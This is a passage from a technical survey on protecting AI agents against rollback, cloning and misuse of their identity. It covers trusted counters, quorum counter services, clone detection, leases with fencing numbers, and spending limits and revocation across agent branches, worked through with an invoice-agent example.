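1. Ordinary software outside the protected program saves both state 7 and r₈ to disk.
2. The protected program checks that state 7 has the summary H₇, as the chip does.
3. It replaces H₇ in the chip with H₈ = Hash(H₇, r₈).
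4. It processes the guess and returns an answer, together with a new encrypted state marked H₈.
5. The machine crashes before the new state reaches the disk.
6. After the restart, the ordinary software supplies state 7 and r₈ again. The protected program computes Hash(H₇, r₈), finds that it matches the chip, and repeats the request.

An attacker who supplies a different guess at step 6 gets a different hash, and the program refuses. Repeating the original guess only produces the original answer. The chip must change at step 3, before any processing. If it changed later, and wrong codes took longer to check than right ones, an attacker could wait as long as a right code takes, cut the power, and start again as if the guess had never happened.

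This recovery works only if the program does exactly the same thing the second time. Memoir treats the time as part of the request and produces random numbers from a seed inside the encrypted state. Zheng and colleagues point out that rollback protection for TEEs assumes deterministic programs, which agents are not. A developer could record each language model output as a request, so that recovery reuses the text instead of regenerating it. It would be easier to leave the model outside and protect only a small conventional program that records spent approvals, failed codes or the next unused signing key. After a crash, that program would repeat a payment request with its original reference, and the bank would recognise the duplicate.

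The security chips of the time were slow, and their specification required them to support only one counter increment every five seconds. Their permanent memory could survive about 100,000 writes, so writing once per second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. An optimised version of Memoir needs only two such writes each time the machine starts, but requires a backup power supply so that it can save its summary before a shutdown. Parno and colleagues measured 76 milliseconds of overhead per request, which the optimisation reduced by 17 milliseconds. *Ariadne*, by Strackx and Piessens, later reduced the wear to a single changed bit of permanent memory per update.

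### Restores that an operator has authorised

A strict counter would also stop the operator from restoring the invoice agent at 10:30 to repair the ledger. Burke and colleagues designed REBOUND to allow authorised rollbacks and block an attacker's. It treats an authorised rollback as a new state. The restored agent would start in state 9, with files copied from state 7, and a tamper-evident log would record who ordered the restore and why.

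REBOUND also protects the list of versions that operators may restore. If the list were an ordinary file, an attacker could show the operator an old copy that still includes a checkpoint the administrator has since withdrawn because it contains malware. REBOUND therefore seals the history and the policy together with the current state.

Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software releases, where a rollback reinstates an earlier version of a program. REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the build time of complex ones. An agent platform could use the same method, provided the log also recorded the 10:02 payment and the restored agent checked the log.

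*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes between detecting a rollback and resisting one. A program that only detects rollbacks stops when it finds an old state, so an attacker can still shut it down, whereas a program that resists them recovers the missing data and continues. Rollbaccine does this for confidential virtual machines by copying disk writes to a backup machine as they happen. If a malicious host restored the invoice agent's disk to its 10:01 state, Rollbaccine would recover the agent's record of the 10:02 payment. An operator who wanted the 10:01 files would need a separate way to request them, because Rollbaccine is meant to hide rollbacks from the application.

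Counters also complicate moving an agent between computers, since the new machine's counter starts at zero. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes TALOS, a system that carries the old value across as an offset. If the old counter was at 42, the program on the new machine adds 42 to the local counter's value. TALOS terminates the program if it has not loaded the offset correctly.

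### Counters held by a group of machines

The first version of Intel's enclave technology, SGX, included trusted counters, but Burke and colleagues note that most newer trusted execution environments (TEEs), including Intel TDX and AMD SEV, have none. Users of these newer TEEs need a separate security chip, a hardware security module or a counter service on other machines.

Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) built such a service, *ROTE*, from enclaves on several computers, which store one another's latest counter values. To save a state, the agent's machine sends the new counter value to the group and waits for the required number of confirmations, called the quorum. After a restart, the machine requests the highest value the group has recorded.

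Any quorum that answers the later question must overlap with the quorum that confirmed the last update, or the answer may be out of date. ROTE allows for up to f members with compromised processors and u members that do not respond. It needs

n = f + 2u + 1 members, with a quorum of q = f + u + 1.

With one compromised member and one silent one, this gives four members and a quorum of three. Any two quorums share at least two members, so at least one shared member is uncompromised and has the latest number. If members can crash but cannot be compromised, a simple majority is enough, such as three out of five.

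Matetic and colleagues conclude that an attacker can break the service's integrity only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. An outsider would find that hard, but a power failure could reset all the machines if they were in one building. Spreading them across cities reduces this risk but makes each update slower.

The counter enclaves must also start as a single group. If an attacker could start two groups, each would confirm its own numbers. ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this at setup. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a public blockchain, so that nobody can register a second group unnoticed. After setup, the enclaves confirm updates among themselves without waiting for the blockchain.

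Nimble (Angel et al., 2023) keeps the latest entry of an append-only list in several small TEEs and the full list in ordinary cloud storage. A cloud provider can replace the machines that run the TEEs over time without losing the ability to detect rollbacks, which suits a service that has to run for years.

| System | What the user must trust | Condition for an update | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
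| Memoir | One machine's security chip and isolation software | The chip accepts the new summary | 76 ms added per request |
| ROTE | The administrator at setup, and all but f of the processors | f + u + 1 of f + 2u + 1 members confirm | 1–2 ms on a fast local network |
| Narrator | The blockchain at setup, and the enclaves | A majority confirms | About 6,000 updates per second at 3–8 ms, with five machines |
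| Nimble | The TEEs, but not the storage | A majority confirms | Tens of thousands of requests per second in under 3.2 ms with storage in memory, or several thousand at about 30 ms with Azure Table |

The tests used different hardware, networks and workloads, so the figures cannot be used to rank the systems. But they suggest that speed would rarely be the obstacle for an agent, because a language model often takes seconds to choose an action and even Memoir's delay is short by comparison.

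### Detection by the clients

A service can also detect rollbacks without trusted counters if its clients store a small amount of state. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes one such protocol, LCM. The enclave numbers all operations and keeps a running hash of them. Each client stores the number and hash from its last operation and sends them with its next request.

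Suppose the manager approves a payment as operation 12 and the host then rolls the enclave back to operation 10. The manager's next request includes the number 12 and its hash. The enclave has no such operation in its history, so it detects the rollback. If the manager never sends another request, the rollback may go unnoticed.

The host could also run two copies and connect the manager to one and an accountant to the other. Each would see a consistent history. With LCM, the host cannot later show either of them the other's new operations without exposing the split. LCM also tells clients when a majority of them have seen an operation. Only one side of a split can contain a majority, so clients on the smaller side stop getting this confirmation for new operations. This may indicate an attack, or the other clients may be offline.

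A key-value store running in an SGX enclave kept 72% to 98% of its throughput when LCM was added. LCM needs no hardware counter, but it suits a service with several regular clients better than an agent that works alone overnight.

### Clones that both hold the latest state

A rollback leaves an agent with an old state, but cloning can produce two agents that are both up to date. If two copies load state 8 while the counter reads 8, both pass the check. After one saves state 9, the other can detect the conflict only by checking the counter again, so a program that checks only at startup may run alongside its clone indefinitely.

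*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens in published designs. SGX prevents anyone from copying a running enclave's memory. It also encrypts saved data with a key specific to the processor and the program, so a copy on another computer cannot read that data. But the host can start any number of enclaves from the same program on the same machine. These enclaves can decrypt one another's saved data, and attestation gives them all the same identity.

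Of the 72 applications in the study, 14 were open to cloning attacks. Three of those had monotonic counters that prevented rollback. Another seven saved no state, so there was nothing to roll back, but an attacker could still clone them. Databases were the most exposed, with nine of 14 vulnerable.

In five of the 14 vulnerable applications, the host could send different clients to different copies, so that one client never saw another's updates. In seven, it could use clones to produce two valid but conflicting saved states. The remaining two were privacy proxies, which mix many users' requests to hide who sent each one. A host can defeat this by giving each user a separate clone and watching its output.

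BI-SGX, one of the applications with a counter, analyses private data. Other researchers had found that its host could swap one stored item for another, and proposed storing a counter value with each item as its index. Briongos and colleagues show how two clones can defeat this fix.

1. The host gives data item d to the first enclave and d′ to the second.
2. The first enclave increments the counter to 21, and the host pauses it.
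3. The second enclave increments the counter to 22.
4. The host lets both continue. Each reads the counter and gets 22.
5. Each encrypts its item with the index 22, and the host can now answer a request for item 22 with either one.

The counter never went backwards. The fault was that incrementing it and reading it were separate steps. A single operation that incremented the counter and returned the result would have given one clone 21 and the other 22.

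The share of vulnerable designs is a rough estimate, because the researchers judged the applications mainly from their written descriptions and left out 55 of the 148 projects in the relevant categories for lack of proper documentation. Most were academic systems. The underlying weakness does not depend on the sample, since Intel acknowledges that SGX cannot distinguish two enclaves running the same program on one machine.

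One application in the study, Proof of Luck, reserves every counter on the machine when it starts. A clone cannot run because no counters are left, but other programs on the machine cannot use counters either.

*No Forking Way* (2023) introduced a less drastic method called CloneBuster. Each enclave fills a chosen part of the processor's cache, a small fast memory, with its own data and measures how long that data takes to read. A clone uses the same part of the cache and keeps pushing the data out, which slows the reads. In tests with a busy program in the background, CloneBuster reached an F1 score of up to 0.99, where 1 would mean no missed clones and no false alarms. It works for SGX because clones that share saved data have to be on the same processor. A snapshot of an ordinary agent sandbox can start on any of the platform's machines, and CloneBuster can't detect a clone on a different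 machine because the two don't share a cache.

### Detecting a copy by its use counter

A remote service can look for copies by counting uses. WebAuthn, the web standard behind security keys and passkeys, has an optional signature counter for this purpose. The device increases the counter with each login and includes the value in the signed response. The website stores the last value it received. If a new value is not higher, someone may have copied the key, and the site decides whether to refuse the login.

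Suppose the invoice agent logs in this way, and a thief clones it when its counter reads 41. The original logs in three more times, with 42, 43 and 44. The clone then sends 42, and the site detects the conflict. But a thief who holds the private key can sign any number, so the clone might send 1,000 instead. The site would accept it and raise the alarm only when the original next logs in, with 45. As with reused refresh tokens, the alarm shows that two copies exist but not which one is legitimate.

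An honest agent restored from an earlier checkpoint sets off the same alarm, unless its counter is stored outside the state that gets restored. Passkeys synchronised between devices usually turn the check off by reporting a counter of zero every time, because several devices hold the same key by design and would otherwise look like clones. A company that deliberately runs ten clones of an agent on one key would have to turn the check off too.

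### Detecting a copy by its changing keys

Secure messaging apps such as Signal change their encryption keys constantly, which can also expose a copy. The simplest change replaces each key with its hash:

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).

This protects old messages, because nobody can compute kᵢ from kᵢ₊₁. But a clone can still compute every later key from the one it copied, so Signal's protocol also adds new secrets. In simplified form, the agent picks a random number a and sends gᵃ, the service picks b and sends gᵇ, and both mix gᵃᵇ into the next key. A clone that only listens has neither a nor b, so it cannot read later messages.

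A clone can also take part in the conversation by sending a value of its own. The service then shares its next key with the clone, and the original's next message fails to decrypt. The software can detect the copy if it treats this failure as a warning.

Cremers, Fairoze, Kiesl and Naska tested this in 2020 by cloning users' devices in several messaging apps. Most of the apps gave much less protection than their protocols could provide. The researchers suspected that the developers chose to tolerate mismatched keys because lost messages and restored phones also cause them. They designed a version that accepts some of these mismatches and still detects clones.

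For a restored agent, the protection depends on generating new random numbers after the restore. If the original and a clone start from the same snapshot and their random number generators produce the same output, the clone can compute the same secret a. It can then combine a with gᵇ, which the service sends openly, to work out the new key and keep listening.

Like refresh-token rotation, both methods can detect a clone only if the original and the clone each make contact. If the original has stopped, the clone can send 42, 43 and 44, or continue the key exchange, without being detected.

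### Leases and fencing numbers

Detection happens after the second copy has acted. To prevent two copies from paying invoices at the same time, a company can require a copy to hold a lease when it pays them. A lease is a permission that expires unless the holder renews it, and a lock service grants it to one copy at a time.

A lease alone is not enough, because a copy may act after its lease has run out. The platform might pause the copy after it checks the lease but before it sends a payment, or a restored machine's clock may be slow. The lock service therefore gives each lease a higher number than the last, called a fencing number. Each request to the payment service includes this number, and the payment service refuses any request whose number is below the highest one issued. Google's lock service Chubby, described in 2006, provides such a number.

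Suppose the company starts agents A and B from the same checkpoint. The lease lasts 30 seconds, and its holder tries to renew it every ten seconds. The company runs a payment gateway in front of the bank, and the gateway checks the numbers.

| Time | Event | Highest number at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 10:40:00 | The lock service grants A lease 33, valid until 10:40:30 | 33 |
| 10:40:10 | A renews its lease until 10:40:40 | 33 |
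| 10:40:12 | A network fault cuts A off from the lock service, but not from the gateway | 33 |
| 10:40:15 | B requests the lease, and the lock service refuses | 33 |
| 10:40:38 | A checks that its lease is valid, and the platform then pauses A | 33 |
| 10:40:40 | A's lease expires, and the lock service registers 34 with the gateway and grants it to B | 34 |
| 10:40:50 | A resumes and sends its payment with number 33, and the gateway refuses it | 34 |

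A's last check was correct when A made it, but A cannot detect that 12 seconds have passed since. The gateway needs only the two numbers, not a clock, to refuse the payment.

The lock service must register 34 before B starts work. If the gateway received the number only with B's first request, and B sent nothing until 10:40:55, the gateway would still accept A's payment at 10:40:50.

This protection reduces availability somewhat. If A had crashed at 10:40:12, no agent could have paid an invoice until 10:40:40, a gap of 28 seconds. With these settings, a crash causes a gap of 20 to 30 seconds. A five-second lease would shorten the gap to at most five seconds. But 1,000 agents that each renew three times per lease would then send 600 renewals a second instead of 100, and a brief network delay could make a healthy agent lose its lease.

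The network fault can also stop all payments until the network recovers. This happens if it cuts off B from the gateway as well as A from the lock service. From 10:40:40, both agents are running, but A has no lease and B, which has one, cannot reach the gateway. The company could avoid this by letting A continue paying without a lease, but then both agents might pay at the same time once B reconnected.

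Few outside services check fencing numbers. A company can check them in its own gateway or signing service, provided its agents can't reach the outside service any other way. For services that don't check, Chubby keeps the lock unavailable for up to a minute after a lease holder fails, so that delayed requests can arrive before another holder starts.

B cannot tell from a lease what A did, so the gateway still needs a record of payments to stop B from paying invoice 118 again.

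A snapshot can also contain the lease. If someone clones A at 10:40:05, both copies have lease number 33 and the gateway accepts both. The platform can require every restored or cloned agent to obtain a new lease before its first request, but a thief's copy will ignore that rule. The gateway can detect the copy by requiring each request under lease 33 to carry the next number in a sequence, because the two copies will soon send the same number. If the lock service identifies agents by a key stored in the snapshot, the thief can also use that key to obtain lease 34, and the gateway will then reject the original. A lease limits the company to one active copy, but which copy that is depends on how the lock service authenticates agents.

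The lock service's lease counter must not go backwards either. If an administrator restores the service from a backup made at 10:40:20, it will have no record of lease 34 and may issue that number again, so the counter needs to be kept where a restore cannot change it.

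## Identifiers, delegation and revocation for copies and branches

A lease lets only one copy of an agent act at a time, but companies often want several copies to work at once, for example to try five approaches and keep the best result. Services then have to decide whether five copies count as one agent or five, which depends on what the agent's identifier refers to. The answer affects how much the copies can spend together, how many votes they get and whether an administrator can shut off just one.

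### A key, an instance, a lineage or a responsible party

An identifier can name a key, a running instance, a lineage, or the person or organisation responsible for the agent. A lineage is an agent and all the branches and clones that descend from it. The table applies each meaning to the invoice agent in three situations: the company restores it after a crash, the company starts five branches from one checkpoint, and a thief starts a copy from a stolen snapshot that contains the agent's key.

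| The identifier names | Restore after a crash | Five parallel branches | Stolen snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key | Same identifier, with no sign of the restore | One identifier for all five | The thief's copy has the same identifier |
| A running instance | New identifier, if the platform assigns one at every start | Five identifiers | The thief's copy can claim the original's identifier |
| A lineage | Same identifier | One identifier for all five | The thief's copy shares the lineage's limits and can lose access with it |
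| The responsible party | Same identifier | One identifier for all five | The company's name appears on the thief's actions |

A key is the easiest of these to check, because the agent can sign a challenge. An instance identifier is more precise, but something outside the agent has to assign and check it, since a clone starts with whatever label the original had. A lineage identifier includes the thief's copy, so a spending limit on the lineage covers that copy too. The responsible party stays the same in all three situations, so the bank knows whom to bill but not which copy sent the payment.

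These meanings work best together. For example, the invoice agent could prove its identity with a key, while the bank applies spending limits to the agent's lineage and the company records the instance in its logs.

Otsuka and colleagues instead divide agent identity into four types: the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the authority a person has delegated. Copies share the first two because they have the same model weights and instructions. A workload identifier can distinguish copies if the platform issues one for each run. None of the four types corresponds to a lineage, so a service that used only these would have no identifier for the group of copies that should share a limit.

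### What the proposals do with an exact copy

Several recent proposals can label copies that an operator registers honestly, but none can tell two exact copies apart by their messages alone, because both would answer every question in the same way.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest rule for copies. A copied or forked agent gets its own identifier, with a record of its parent. The identifier is a DID (decentralised identifier), a name that anyone can look up to find the agent's public key. The record can be a verifiable credential, a signed statement about the agent. In the paper's example, the record is "SpawnedBy" followed by the parent's identifier and a time.

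Five registered branches would therefore have five names and a common parent. It is less clear what should happen after a restore. Huang and colleagues let a long-lived agent keep its identifier through a restart if its "core attributes and memory persist". The 10:30 restore keeps the invoice agent's core attributes but discards half an hour of its memory. If the agent keeps its identifier, that identifier refers to two different histories. If it gets a new one, other services have to be told that the new agent has taken over the old one's work.

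A thief has no reason to register a stolen copy and can use the original's identifier and key instead. If parent agents sign their own children's credentials, the thief can also use the copied key to issue a valid "SpawnedBy" credential to the copy. It would be safer for the platform to sign these credentials with a key that no agent's snapshot contains.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the agent's current condition. The agent's controller generates the agent's keys and registers its DID on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Before working with the agent, another agent challenges it to prove its identity and to give evidence of its context and workload. This is meant to catch an agent that forges an identity or misreports its state. A fresh clone has the original's key and context, so it can pass both checks. Even after the clone's context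 diverges from the original's, the verifier needs a record of the original's context to tell them apart.

The framework in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of evidence: a fingerprint of the model, a fingerprint of the agent's behaviour, a DID with its key, and a signed delegation from a human owner. The model fingerprint includes a hash of the model's weights. Ramil and colleagues call this hash a partial identifier because all agents running the same release of a model share it.

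The behavioural fingerprint uses measurements such as response time and the share of requests the agent refuses. In one worked example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alert if the response time differs from normal by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an alert and may mean that someone has replaced the model. A clone runs the original model, so it should behave normally. If a thief ran the clone on a slower computer, the delay might trigger the alert, but not if it were only 30 milliseconds.

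Ramil and colleagues also prove that an attacker who lacks a registered agent's private key has only a negligible chance of impersonating that agent. The theorem does not apply to someone who copied the key from a snapshot. The proof also assumes that different agents have different identifiers. But the framework derives each identifier from a public key, so two clones with the same key have the same identifier, and they either count as one agent or violate the assumption.

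South's OpenID Foundation report focuses mainly on distinguishing an agent from its user. Many services record an agent's request as if the user had sent it. South recommends delegation, where the credential names both the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. The bank could then see that the invoice agent sent a payment on the manager's behalf. But if two clones present the same credential, it names the same manager and agent both times. South also suggests adding the agent's model, provider and version to its identity token, but clones share those too.

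Otsuka and colleagues point out that identity systems for people can rely on a face or fingerprint, which stays with one body, while agents have no biometric equivalent and are easy to copy. They conclude that hardware attestation makes copying harder but does not rule it out, because an attacker can set up protected hardware on more than one machine.

### A $100 limit and five branches

Suppose a manager allows an agent to spend $100 on reports from a research database, and the platform then starts five branches from one checkpoint. If each branch's token carries the $100 limit and each branch tracks its own spending, the five can spend $500 in total. If the database keeps one balance for the whole lineage, the branches can spend at most $100 in total, however many there are.

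The agent may already have spent part of its allowance before the checkpoint. If the limit is L, the agent has spent s, and n branches continue from the checkpoint, the most they can spend in total is

s + n(L − s).

With $40 already spent, five branches that can each spend the remaining $60 could bring the total to 40 + 5 × 60 = $340. The same total is possible without simultaneous branches if an operator restores one agent four times, each time after it has used up its allowance.

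Scope attenuation, a common rule for delegation described by Otsuka and colleagues, does not prevent this. It requires each delegation to narrow the permissions it passes on and never widen them. Five tokens for $100 each obey this rule because none allows more than the original token did. The rule works for permissions that don't run out, such as reading a folder. For money, the platform must also ensure that the branches' limits total no more than the parent has left.

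It could do this by giving each branch $20. The branches then don't need to check a shared balance, which helps if they work in different places or lose contact with one another. But a branch that needs a $30 report cannot buy it, even if the other four have $80 between them. If someone clones one of the branches, the total also rises to $120.

A shared balance avoids both problems, provided the database checks and updates it in a single step, as with a record of spent tokens. A thief's copy that uses the original's key would draw on the same $100, so it could use up the honest agent's allowance but not add to it. A copy that registered as a new, unrelated agent would escape the limit if every new identifier came with its own allowance. A manager should therefore have to grant each allowance, or the service should charge it to the company's account.

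Ramil and colleagues give an example with higher stakes, in which an owner, Alice, authorises an agent to trade up to $50,000 during a fixed period. A program on the blockchain checks four things before each trade: that Alice owns the agent, that she delegated this permission, that the period has not ended, and that she has not revoked the delegation. None of these checks adds up earlier trades. If $50,000 is the limit for a single trade, two clones could each make any number of trades that size. To enforce a total, the program would have to keep a running balance. It could do this reliably because every copy has to trade through it and restoring an agent does not change the blockchain.

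### Quotas, votes and reputation

Other limits multiply in the same way if a service applies them to each identifier. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent with a monthly quota of 10 million characters at a translation service. If five branches have separate identifiers and each gets the standard quota, together they can translate 50 million characters a month. If they share the lineage's quota, each gets an average of 2 million, and the parallel work may stall. The company could buy a larger quota for the lineage, which would at least let the provider see the extra use.

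In a vote, giving each branch of an agent its own identifier can do more harm than having the branches share one. Suppose four of five agents oppose a new supplier, and the fifth, which is in favour, branches into five before the vote. The supplier wins five to four if each identifier gets a vote, but loses four to one if each lineage gets one.

Otsuka and colleagues warn that someone could run hundreds of instances with a single credential to inflate a vote or a reputation score. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. A service can stop it by counting each credential once, but not if every branch has its own credential. The service could instead count all branches of the same parent as one agent, but this fails if the operator conceals the parent and registers each branch as an unrelated agent.

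Ramil and colleagues rely on the blockchain's registration fee to discourage one party from registering many identities, and their impersonation theorem does not cover this case. Xu and colleagues report that fees in their system stayed below one dollar on an Ethereum test network. At a dollar each, 1,000 identities would cost $1,000, which might deter a spammer but not someone trying to win a vote on a million-dollar contract. Giving each responsible party one vote is a stronger rule, though the service has to check that the parties are real and independent.

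Huang and colleagues propose that agents issue each other signed ratings, which attach to the rated agent's identifier. Such a system needs a rule for which ratings a new branch inherits. If new branches start with no ratings, a company loses its agent's good record whenever it restores the agent under a new identifier. If they inherit the parent's ratings, an operator can start five well-rated branches, let one cheat a customer, and keep using the other four. If the whole lineage shared one record, the cheating would lower the rating of all five. That record should also exclude ratings that branches of the same agent give one another.

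Huang and colleagues let a rated agent store its own ratings or publish them to a shared ledger. An agent that stores them itself can lose a bad rating when it is restored to an earlier state, or withhold it.

### Revoking one branch or the whole lineage

An administrator can revoke a single branch's access only if that branch has its own credential. If five branches share a key, revoking that key stops all five. Huang and colleagues propose three levels of response for agents with separate credentials. The administrator can withdraw one permission and leave the agent running, deactivate the agent's identifier, or end all its sessions at once. To end the sessions, a central service marks them as terminated, and software in front of each tool or service checks that record before passing on a request.

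To decide which branches to revoke, an administrator needs a record of where each one started. Suppose a malicious web page takes control of the invoice agent at 10:20. Branch B comes from the 10:01 checkpoint and branch C from one taken at 10:25. C's memory may contain the attacker's instructions, while B's predates them. The administrator should stop the original and C, and can let B continue unless the attacker also copied a key that B uses.

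The record must give both the checkpoint time and the branch's start time. If the platform started B at 10:40, a record containing only "spawned by the invoice agent at 10:40" would make B look compromised.

The safer way to revoke a whole lineage is for services to check a branch's ancestors at every request and refuse the branch if any ancestor has lost access. An administrator who instead cancelled the lineage's members one by one would miss any branch started later from an old snapshot. A thief's copy that uses the original's credential also fails the ancestor check. A copy that registers as an unrelated agent passes, but it has none of the lineage's permissions unless it can still use another credential from the snapshot.

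Snapshots can also outlast the agents they came from. South recommends that companies delete a retired agent's identity, not just its current credentials, from every connected system. If someone later starts the agent from an old snapshot, it will no longer have an identity in those systems. Companies also have to delete the identities of the agent's branches.

A restore can undo a revocation if the agent keeps its own list of revoked credentials. Suppose a supplier revokes its agent's credential at 10:15 and the invoice agent adds the credential to its list. After the restore from the 10:01 checkpoint, that entry is gone, and the invoice agent may accept new bank details from whoever holds the revoked credential.

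Ramil and colleagues address this by requiring verifiers to read revocations from the blockchain's settled record rather than a local copy. For speed, they also let a verifier save the result of a check briefly and discard it when the registry sends notice of a change. A restored verifier could recover a saved result after missing or forgetting that notice. After a restore, it should discard all saved results and request the current revocation list before accepting any credentials.

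Even a correct list takes time to update. In the example with Alice, trades above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks (the batches in which a blockchain records transactions), or about 13 minutes. A revocation needs about 20 blocks to become final, so after the agent submits a large trade, Alice has about 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, to start a revocation that will stop it. Trades of $10,000 or less don't wait, so a stolen copy could make many of them before the revocation takes effect.

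### Which branch made the payment

Suppose the bank did pay invoice 118 twice. An investigator could tell from the following log entries whether one agent made a mistake, two clones ran at once, or someone restored the agent between the two payments.

| Field | First payment | Second payment |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02 | 10:35 |
| Responsible party | The company | The company |
| Person who gave the authority | The manager | The manager |
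| Lineage | Invoice agent | Invoice agent |
| Instance | 1 | 2 |
| Started from | New agent | Instance 1, 10:01 checkpoint |
| Reason for start | Normal start | Restore by an operator at 10:30 |
| Approval used | Invoice 118, 10:00 | Invoice 118, 10:00 |

The last four rows show that the second payment came from a restored agent that reused an approval. A log with only the time, the company and the agent's name would show one agent paying twice. The platform also has to record when it stopped instance 1 to show whether the two instances ran at the same time.

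Huang and colleagues recommend logging the time, the agent's identifier and readable name, the action's target, a hash of the inputs, the credentials the agent presented, any other agents involved, the result, and the policy that allowed the action. These fields would distinguish five branches with different identifiers. But no field records a restore, so an agent restored under the same identifier would appear to have one continuous history.

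They also want agents to sign important actions, so that nobody can later deny taking them. But if five branches share a key, a signature does not show which branch made it. The instance number therefore has to come from outside the agent. The platform can assign the number when it starts the machine, and a gateway that recognises the machine's network link can add it to each request.

Like the log of external effects, this log has to stay outside the recovery boundary. Services also need to record a common request number so that an investigator can match their entries. Otsuka and colleagues note that calls to MCP tools end up in separate logs, with nothing to connect a user's request to the calls it caused. They also cite a 2026 survey in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between their agents.

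### NIST and other official work

Official work on agent identity was at an early stage when Otsuka and colleagues published their survey in April 2026. That February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence had released a concept paper naming five areas for work: authenticating agents, authorising their actions, making those actions hard to deny, controlling prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads), and governance. The paper contains no implementation guidance. The same month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another US government body, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to develop standards that let different systems work together.

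Singapore's Cyber Security Agency gave more specific guidance in October 2025. It calls for short-lived tokens and a registry of trusted agents, and it prohibits one agent from passing privileges to another without explicit authorisation. Such a registry could hold parent and branch records, but it would omit any copy that nobody registered.

The European Union's digital identity wallets are for citizens, but their cryptography could later support agents. South describes an experimental extension to SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and remove user accounts. The extension would give each agent an account with a named owner, so an administrator could delete the agent from many services at once.

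Naming a responsible party does not settle who pays for a mistake. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their records can link an agent to its owner but cannot make the owner pay more than the collateral locked in the system. The survey lists two problems with copies that still need research, tying a credential to one running instance and detecting when someone has replicated it.
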